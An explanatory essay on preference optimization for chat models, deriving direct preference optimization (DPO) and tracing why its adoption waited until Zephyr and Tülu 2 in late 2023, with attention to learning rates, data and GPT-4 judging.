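# Why promising alignment algorithms go unused until someone makes them work in practice

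## Preference optimization and what counts as a convincing use

Preference optimization is a stage of building a chat model in which developers train it to favour the kind of answer that people, or an AI judge standing in for them, preferred. It is part of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and nearly every widely used chat model has gone through some form of it.

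Researchers have published many algorithms for preference optimization, but for some of them, months or years passed before anyone built a model that made other people want to use them too. The best-documented case is direct preference optimization (DPO), which a group based mainly at Stanford posted in May 2023. It had little visible effect on released models until that autumn. DPO's core formula was the same in October as in May, so the delay must have come from the training settings, the data, the starting model, the software, or the attention people gave it. To tell these causes apart, a reader needs to know how a chat model is made, what DPO computes, and which dates to use when measuring the delay.

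### From a base model to a chat model

The process starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later-stage training, describes as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Nathan Lambert (2026) gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When he prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

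Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in the repair. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format, which the later stages depend on. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports that a base model trained with DPO without SFT first learned nothing useful from the preferences.

Preference optimization trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an excellent one. Unlike demonstrations, pairs show the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

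Preference optimization can produce large gains. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Human labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had only been pretrained.

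Recent recipes usually add a further stage of reinforcement learning, often on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams repeat the stages and keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

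### Classic RLHF

Before DPO, the standard form of preference optimization was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual model for RLHF is InstructGPT, which has three steps after SFT.

1. Collect preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.
2. Train a reward model. This is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher for answers people prefer.
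3. Optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Step 2 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Then the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is

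$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. (That happens to be about how often Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another, so the labels are a noisy signal to begin with.) Training the reward model means adjusting it until the observed choices come out as probable as possible.

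Step 3 has a built-in danger. A reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data, and a language model that chases reward freely will wander off into text that scores well and reads badly. So developers charge a penalty for drift. They keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

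Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the answers this model writes. The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets how strong the penalty for drift is.

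PPO can optimize this quantity, but it involves running several large models and generating new text throughout training, which requires a lot of memory and complex software.

### How DPO does without the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same objective and shows in four steps that the separate reward model is unnecessary.

First, solve the objective on paper. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

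$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then divides by the total of these products, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because the objective can be rearranged as $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this policy, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal. The formula can't be used directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write.

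Second, turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\rho^*(x,y)=\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is how many times likelier the best model makes an answer than the reference model does.

Third, we substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. This term cancels, which removes the sum that nobody could compute.

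Fourth, replace the ideal $\pi^*$ by the model actually in training, $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ for its weights), and ask that the labelled choices be as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho_\theta(x,y_c)-\log\rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares the model in training with the reference model. The average now runs over a fixed file of preference pairs, so the model does not have to generate anything during training. The loss itself takes about four lines of code. It still defines an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, scaled by $\beta$. This is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language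 Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

Dropping $Z(x)$ loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best model, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can represent every such family of rewards. But this result only concerns where the optimum lies. The four steps don't determine how large each update should be, how many times to go through the data, or what data to use, and a developer who gets those wrong can end up with a bad model even though the loss is correct.

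### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,(g_c-g_r)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big).$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, the direction in which a change of weights raises it fastest, and $g_r$ is the same for the rejected answer. The bracket makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The weight $w$ decides how hard a given pair pulls. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the two answers the wrong way round by a wide margin, and it fades towards 0 once the ranking is safely right, so training effort goes to the pairs the model still gets wrong. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the course that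 goes with his book, labels it simply "how wrong". It matters in practice: when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the model could degenerate. (Anyone checking the algebra should know that the paper's appendix prints the chosen and rejected terms the wrong way round in this derivation. The main text has them right.)

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. These log-probabilities are made up but typical, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of many token probabilities and so is tiny. The margin is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss.

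| State of the model | log-prob. of chosen | log-prob. of rejected | Margin | Probability given to the label | Loss | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Moved the right way | −39 | −42 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Moved the wrong way | −43 | −36 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Both answers less likely | −41 | −46 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

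At the start the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero, even though the model assigns the rejected answer a higher probability. In the second row the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 4, a gap of 5, so the margin is $0.1\times5=0.5$. Both the loss and the weight are now lower than at the start.

The last row has the lowest loss in the table, even though the chosen answer is less likely than when training began. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Lambert shows the gap widening in a real training run while the chosen answer's probability drifts down. The probability that both answers lose goes to other text, which the pair doesn't specify. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a DPO run is going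 well.

### The settings a developer has to choose

Developers fix a handful of numbers before training starts. These are the hyperparameters, and much of the story of DPO turns on them.

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights, and the learning rate scales the size of each change. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 2e-5 for SFT and 5e-7 (0.0000005) for DPO, forty times smaller. The default in the DPO paper was 1e-6.

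Beta governs how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. To give a label a probability of 90%, the model needs a gap of about $2.2/\beta$ between its two log-ratios. That gap is 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, so a larger $\beta$ lets the model fit the data while moving less from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarization and 0.1 otherwise. $\beta$ changes which model is optimal, while the learning rate changes only how training gets there. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to restrain the model.

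A batch is the group of examples whose gradients the software averages to make one update to the weights. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 32, one epoch takes 2,000 updates and three epochs take 6,000.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training small added matrices. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the fixed weights, at the SFT stage. It came close to full training on conventional language tasks but scored about 20% lower on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 judges open-ended answers. If a group uses such techniques to try out a new method on a small budget, its results may partly reflect the limits of the techniques rather than the method itself.

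### Three dates

The delay between an algorithm's publication and its first convincing use starts with the paper and any demonstration in it. For DPO, that was May 2023. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on three tasks (continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts, and answering single questions) with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best, and the paper reports almost no hyperparameter tuning. The demonstration was respectable, but it was run by the people who knew the method best, on models well below the leading ones of the time, and it left open whether DPO would make a good general chat model.

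There are two ways to date the end of a method's period of disuse. One is the first convincing use, when a model's results first lead others to adopt the method. That model usually comes from people other than the method's authors. The other is repeated independent adoption, when several teams with no members in common are using the method in models they release.

For DPO, the usual choice for first convincing use is Zephyr-7B, a chat model that Hugging Face released in October 2023, which makes the delay five months. Counting to the second adopter makes it six, since Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed in November. But Lambert is an author of both, and Ivison and colleagues state that they reused Zephyr's hyperparameters for Tülu 2. Tülu 2 is therefore rather poor evidence that separate teams were adopting DPO independently, though it is good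 evidence that the recipe works on a model ten times the size. A separate team had adopted DPO by December 2023, when the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and stated that it had trained the model with SFT and DPO. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B followed in 2024 with DPO or variants of it. If the test is independent adoption, the delay ended in late 2023 or in 2024, depending on how many separate teams one requires. Lambert, who is the main source for this history and took part in it, calls the gap "a brief delay" in his book's chapter on these algorithms, which is accurate if the delay ended with Zephyr.

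The choice of end date matters even more for RLHF itself. In the 2017 paper usually cited as its origin, Paul Christiano and others trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Researchers first applied the approach to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT came in 2022. So the delay is two years or five, depending on what counts as convincing. Christiano was also an author of the 2019 and 2022 papers, so neither was strictly an independent use. Measuring one method's delay up to its first success and another's up to general adoption would show a difference even if both methods had caught on equally fast.

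The first convincing use is a more informative end date than repeated adoption for finding causes, because one can ask what a particular team did that earlier users had not. However, people can identify it only in hindsight, by asking what persuaded them. Repeated adoption is easier to verify, but it also reflects fashion, the length of product cycles and the arrival of rival methods. It also doesn't mean that a method is the best available. Lambert now thinks that DPO leads to a solid model, but that laboratories with more engineers can reach higher peak performance by other means.

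These are all public dates, and companies may use a method long before they mention it, if they mention it at all. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. He also writes that when DPO first came out, people "in top labs were getting immense benefit" from it, though he names no laboratory and gives no dates. If some company had DPO working well in the summer of 2023, the five months measure how long the knowledge took to become public, and secrecy held everyone else back as much as any difficulty in the method did. Private failures are even harder to see, because a team that tried DPO that summer, got a poor model and moved on had little reason to publish the result. Nobody can say how many groups tried it before Zephyr or which settings they used.

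## How DPO went from paper to adoption in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues posted the DPO paper on 29 May 2023. Later accounts of the delay in adoption depend on what a careful reader could have learned from the paper, especially which settings it gave, so its experiments are worth examining beyond the headline results.

### The experiments in the May paper

The first of the three tests was the most controlled. Rafailov and colleagues took GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, gave it the first few tokens of film reviews and trained it to continue them in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method earned for a given amount of drift from the reference model. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to create six preference pairs per opening. They then did 22 training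 runs, using several methods and varying how strongly drift was limited, including four values of β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The two methods share an objective, so this was evidence that DPO gets closer to the optimum.

The second test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. Besides the GPT-4 comparison, the group showed summaries from both methods to people, who preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of these articles to human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

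The dialogue test was the closest to what people later wanted from DPO, but also the weakest. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, on 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had collected and labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They found a public PPO model for comparison, but no prompt or sampling temperature they tried made it better than the base model. They instead compared DPO with a stand-in that drew 128 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this compute-heavy procedure, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 rated above the chosen answers in the dataset. The result was good, but for general chat the paper had no working PPO baseline and no model larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

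The paper's conclusion includes the sentence that people remembered, that DPO matched or beat existing methods with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". This could mean that the researchers tried few settings and did well, or that DPO works across a wide range of settings. The experiments support only the first reading. The researchers varied little apart from β in the film-review test, and they say they did not meaningfully tune even β for the summaries. If their starting values happened to be good, they would have had no reason to find out how bad the others were.

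### The summer of 2023

Trying DPO took little compute from early on. Rafailov and colleagues released their code with a worked example, dated 21 June 2023, that trains Pythia-2.8B with DPO in about two and three-quarter hours on four A100 GPUs, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip at the time. They also presented the paper at a workshop at ICML 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

DPO reached many more users when Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, added it to TRL, its library for preference optimization and related training. The release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, credit Kashif Rasul with the new trainer, and the *trl* page on the package index piwheels dates version 0.5.0 to 2 August 2023. Rasul and several other contributors to that release later built Zephyr. For the first two of the five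 months before Zephyr, then, anyone who wanted DPO had to use the paper's code or write their own. A ready-made trainer was available for the other three months, but no notable model appeared in that time.

There is little commentary from that summer. At the end of August, the data-labelling company Argilla and the consultancy MantisNLP published a tutorial called *RLHF and alternatives* (2023). *RLHF and alternatives* praises DPO as stable and lightweight, repeats the claim that it removes the need for extensive hyperparameter tuning, and walks the reader through TRL's trainer, but it reports no trained model.

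Lambert remembers "a fierce debate" about whether DPO should replace reinforcement learning. In *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that the argument had been running since June and that people kept asking when someone would use DPO in a notable large model. Sceptics doubted it on theoretical grounds. DPO learns the reward and the policy together from a fixed dataset, so, unlike classic RLHF, it gets no feedback on text the model generates during training. Many experts Lambert spoke to thought this was a basic limitation that would show at scale.

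Lambert had also heard of at least one company that tried DPO and decided against it, and he knew of no commercial model trained with it. This seems to conflict with his later remark that people in top laboratories were getting immense benefit from DPO when it came out, though he may have learned of that afterwards. DPO may have been worse than PPO at this scale, as the sceptics thought, or the company may have run it badly. Nobody published the settings the company used, so it is impossible to tell which.

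### Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face set out to build a good small chat model without human labelling, using the output of other models at each stage. They started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the best base model of its size.

For SFT, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of it capitalized words incorrectly and responded to questions about how to clean a car by saying it had no personal experiences. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered out the unhelpful answers, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

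The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, four language models had written an answer, and GPT-4 had scored the answers on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, rather than taking the worst, because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder task for DPO.

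The experiments needed modest compute, typically two to four hours on 16 A100s. After one epoch of SFT, the team ran DPO for three epochs with β at 0.1, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate that rose to 5e-7 over the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly.

On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10, Zephyr-7B scored 7.34. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, Llama 2-Chat was slightly ahead, with a win rate of 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. Zephyr drew attention because it roughly matched the best-known open RLHF model with a tenth of the parameters, an afternoon of training and no human labels.

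Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per stage, to find out which stages mattered. The last row shows the finished Zephyr for comparison.

| Training after the base model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, % wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO for one epoch | 7.00 | 86.1 |
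| SFT, then DPO for three epochs (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

The model in the third row learned to imitate the highest-rated answers in UltraFeedback and got worse, while DPO on the same dataset made the model better. So good new answers alone can't explain the gain, and the comparison with rejected answers must have contributed.

The size of the gain is less certain. One epoch of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench but had no detectable effect on AlpacaEval, where the 0.4-point gain was within the margin of error of about 1.2 points. AlpacaEval scores clearly improved only with the second and third epochs. By then the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop, but its chat scores kept rising. Lambert warned in Interconnects that people often treat MT-Bench differences between such runs as noise, and that research labs habitually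 pick the run with the highest score.

The table also shows that most of what let Mistral 7B compete with Llama 2-Chat 70B was in place before DPO began. SFT alone had already brought Mistral 7B to 6.64, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned version scored 6.84.

### Tülu 2

The obvious doubt about Zephyr was whether its method would work on larger models. Tunstall and colleagues listed as a limitation that they had not tried it on a model as large as Llama 2 70B. Ivison and colleagues applied DPO to a model of that size in their Tülu 2 paper, submitted on 17 November 2023.

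Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the team's first run at 70 billion parameters with Zephyr's hyperparameters converged and gave a strong model. He said a first run had never succeeded before in his career. The settings on the Hugging Face model card match Zephyr's, including the warm-up and the number of epochs. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 5 points in the first epoch of DPO and 4 in the second, and hardly changed in the third.

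Developers usually expect to search for new settings when a model grows tenfold, so success with unchanged settings makes it less likely that Zephyr's result was luck. But this was only one run, which took several weeks, and Lambert wrote that the team would need time for the follow-up experiments.

### The learning rate was already in the paper

The usual explanation for the delay is that DPO needed a much smaller learning rate than people were using, and that the Zephyr team found it. Lambert is the main source for this, and he has stated it more firmly over time. In November 2023 he wrote that a lower learning rate seemed to be a large part of the progress, and that he suspected UltraFeedback had helped too. In *Tülu 3*, a later essay about the next model in the series, he calls the breakthrough models "all contingent on finding a better, lower, learning rate". He adds that Christopher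 Manning, a DPO co-author, thanked him for "saving DPO".

The DPO paper's default learning rate, 1e-6, was only twice Zephyr's. Rafailov and colleagues list it in their appendix, with a batch size of 64 and a warm-up over 150 steps. Lambert notes that many practitioners regard 3e-4 as the ordinary default, which is 300 times the paper's value and 600 times Zephyr's. So copying the appendix would have taken someone nearly all the way from the ordinary default to Zephyr's setting.

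Even the remaining factor of two may mean little, because Zephyr's batches were also half the size. The two groups used optimizers (RMSprop and AdamW) that make each step roughly proportional to the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. How far a model can move in one pass through the data therefore depends on the learning rate times the number of updates. With 64,000 pairs, the paper's settings give 1,000 updates at 1e-6, and Zephyr's give 2,000 at 5e-7. The product is 0.001 in both cases. (This is rough, since Zephyr's rate declined during training and Zephyr made three passes.)

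A configuration file on Hugging Face shows that the small learning rate was public in the summer of 2023. The paper's appendix alone doesn't prove this, because the current text dates from July 2024. The file records a DPO run started on 16 July 2023 on the tiny model Pythia-70M, with a learning rate of 1e-6, RMSprop and 150 warm-up steps. Its format looks like that of the authors' code, and its values match the appendix. So at least one outsider was using the small learning rate three months before Zephyr, probably without having to choose it.

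Developers may have missed the right learning rate because they didn't have to run the code released with the DPO paper, which included it. One of DPO's attractions was that they could instead paste a few lines into an existing training program, but that program would keep its own learning rate. This fits Lambert's description of those months, when he says people were generally trying to carry recipes over from PPO.

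The instructions in circulation didn't warn users about the learning rate. In the guide to their code, Rafailov and colleagues recommend a β between 0.1 and 0.5 and tell users that, beyond the choice of model, the only options they might want to change are those of the DPO loss. They don't mention the learning rate. This was fair advice for users of their own program, but it could mislead anyone using other code. Argilla's tutorial repeats the range for β and lists the learning rate among the arguments to fill in, but gives no value for it. An example script from Hugging Face had a default learning rate of 5e-4, though it was written for LoRA, which usually takes larger values. Clay (2024) reprinted the script in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) Training Note* in January 2024.

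Argilla's tutorial also got the reference model wrong. It tells readers to use the checkpoint from before SFT, but the paper uses the SFT model. As a result, the margin between the two answers no longer starts at zero, and training keeps the model close to one that continues text rather than one that chats. Nobody knows how many people followed the advice, but the mistake shows how quickly details can be passed on incorrectly, even in a careful introduction by people who admired the method.

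The small learning rate that worked was available, but most potential users either did not see it or did not see that it mattered. It seems they were missing the fact that DPO fails at ordinary learning rates. The paper contains no run at a larger rate, and the group behind it had barely tuned anything, so they may not have known this either. The Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams deserve credit for making the small learning rate widely known, though not for discovering it.

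### Other things that changed by October

Even if the right learning rate was available by July at the latest, two of Zephyr's main ingredients were not, which partly explains why nobody produced a similar model in August. The papers on Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback both date from October 2023, the same month as Zephyr. A developer who knew the correct learning rate in June would have had to use an older base model and older preference data, such as Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues.

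Comparing the three best-documented uses of DPO from that year helps to separate the possible causes.

| | Dialogue test in the DPO paper | Zephyr-7B | Tülu 2 DPO 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
| SFT data | Chosen answers from the preference data | UltraChat, filtered | Mix of human and synthetic data |
| Preference data | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |
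| Who labelled the pairs | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Peak learning rate | 1e-6 | 5e-7 | 5e-7 |
| Training code | The authors' own | TRL | Separate version in JAX |
| Judge in the chat tests | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |

Zephyr and Tülu 2 both succeeded despite having different base models, SFT data and training code, so their success is unlikely to have depended on Mistral 7B or some peculiarity of TRL. Both used the small learning rate and UltraFeedback, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more or whether both were needed.

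The first column is slight evidence that a small learning rate was not enough. There, DPO used almost the same learning rate as Zephyr, but with a weaker base model and human-labelled data, and the result was respectable but persuaded few people to adopt it. Neither Zephyr nor Tülu 2 directly tests whether a small learning rate was necessary. Tunstall and colleagues varied the training stages and the number of epochs, but they did not publish the two runs that would have come close to settling the question, one with UltraFeedback at a conventional learning rate and one with older preference data at 5e-7.

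Timing alone slightly favors better data over the learning rate as the explanation for DPO's first success, since UltraFeedback and that success both came in October, while a learning rate of 1e-6 had been in use since the summer. I would not put much weight on this, because people who didn't know the right learning rate could not have exploited better data. Ivison and colleagues credited several developments when they announced Tülu 2 on their institute's website in December. They wrote that since their first Tülu models earlier that year, better base models and datasets had come out, and new methods such as DPO had shown promise.

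### GPT-4 as both rater and judge

The success is harder to interpret because GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback and then graded the models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Training on UltraFeedback pushes a model towards answers that GPT-4 scores highly, including any that people wouldn't prefer. If GPT-4 overrates long or confident answers, both the training and the tests reward them. Lambert called this a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Tunstall and colleagues name it as the main limitation of their study, noting that GPT-4 is known to favour models trained on its output, and wordy answers that may be wrong.

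One of their own examples shows how a judge who attends mostly to presentation could give a wrong answer a good score. They picked a question about a startup's spending to illustrate how well the DPO model follows instructions in mathematics. In its second answer, the model clearly lists $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 for three years but gives the total as $12,000 instead of $14,000. The SFT model did worse.

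The DPO paper had also used GPT-4 as a judge, but its preference labels for summaries and dialogues came from people, so the rater and the judge were different. Rafailov and colleagues also checked GPT-4's judgments against people's. In comparisons of DPO's summaries with PPO's, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. These results support using GPT-4 in place of human judges of summaries. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-4 can reliably judge a model trained for three epochs on GPT-4's own preferences, because such training tends to produce outputs on which the judge and people disagree.

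Tests that don't use GPT-4 as judge offer some protection. Zephyr beat the other 7B chat models in the paper on four multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored 61.4%, against 55.4% for Mistral's instruction-tuned version. However, the paper does not compare Zephyr's scores on these tests before and after DPO, so DPO may have added nothing to them. Some questions from TruthfulQA, one of the four tests, also appear among UltraFeedback's prompts, which compromises that result. On TyDiQA, which asks questions in many languages, Lambert reports that DPO badly hurt both Zephyr and Tülu 2.

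DPO probably did make both models better to talk to. Tülu 2's answers were shorter than those of comparable open models, so its score is harder to attribute to wordiness, and Lambert thought that users of both models seemed happy. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scores that persuaded people came from the same model that had supplied the training signal.

### What rests on Lambert's word

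Lambert worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, and Tunstall and colleagues also cite him as one of the people behind TRL. He openly raises many of the doubts above himself, but much of the credit in the learning-rate story goes to his own teams.

Much of this history can be checked without relying on his memory, because the learning rate in the DPO paper, the July configuration file, the date of TRL's trainer and the settings on Tülu 2's model card are all on record. Zephyr's scores come from a paper he wrote with thirteen other people. People outside his circle also admired DPO. *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter from the online-teaching company deeplearning.ai, expresses a wish to give the authors a standing ovation, and Phan, in *Post fine-tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, notes that the paper was among the best at NeurIPS 2023, another leading conference.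 This praise was for the idea, and it doesn't explain why DPO took until October to work in a chat model.

There is little evidence for that outside Lambert's writing. He is the source for the claims that people had tried DPO and been disappointed, that their learning rates were too high, and that Tülu 2 worked on its first run. Manning's thanks would be valuable evidence because he is a DPO author, but Lambert is the source for those too. The best independent evidence is in the Zephyr paper's acknowledgements, where Tunstall and colleagues thank three DPO authors, Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov and Archit Sharma, for "sharing their insights on DPO". They don't say what the insights were. If the learning rate was among them, the Zephyr team got it directly from researchers who had already been using it.

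## Why the learning rate had to be so small

In 2023, DPO worked with learning rates of 1e-6 in the original paper and 5e-7 for Zephyr, which look implausibly small next to the common default of 3e-4. Arithmetic explains part of the difference. The rest of the explanation combines experimental findings with reasonable guesses. The experiments also show that no single learning rate is right for every model.

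### How far the optimizer can move a weight

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Plain gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so a weak gradient means a small step. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of its recent gradients and $v$ of their squares, and changes the weight by

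$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at the same value $g$, then $m=g$ and $\sqrt{v}=|g|$, and the weight moves by $\eta$. Making every gradient a hundred times larger changes nothing, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow together. The learning rate is therefore roughly the distance that a weight moves in one step. The distance is shorter when the gradient keeps changing sign, since $m$ then averages out towards zero. (A sudden large gradient can push a step somewhat above $\eta$, so the limits below are approximate.)

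The same learning rate can produce a very different step size without Adam, because plain gradient descent multiplies the rate by the gradient. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters this way at a rate of 2e-4, 400 times Zephyr's. But the average gradient at the first step was about 0.008 times β. With β at 0.01, an average weight moved by about 1.6e-8, or one thirtieth of a full step at Zephyr's peak rate.

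Zephyr's settings show how far a weight can move over a whole training run. Its three epochs took about 6,000 steps. The learning rate rose linearly from zero to 5e-7 and then fell linearly back to zero, so it averaged 2.5e-7. If every step pushed a weight in the same direction, the weight would move by $6{,}000\times2.5\times10^{-7}=0.0015$. If the pushes were random, they would mostly cancel, and the weight would typically end up 0.00002 from where it started. The table repeats the calculation for higher peak learning rates.

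| Peak learning rate | Where the value comes from | Most a weight can move | Typical movement if pushes are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | Zephyr, DPO stage | 0.0015 | 0.00002 |
| 2e-5 | Zephyr, SFT stage | 0.06 | 0.0009 |
| 5e-5 | A hundred times Zephyr's DPO rate | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| 3e-4 | A common default | 0.9 | 0.013 |

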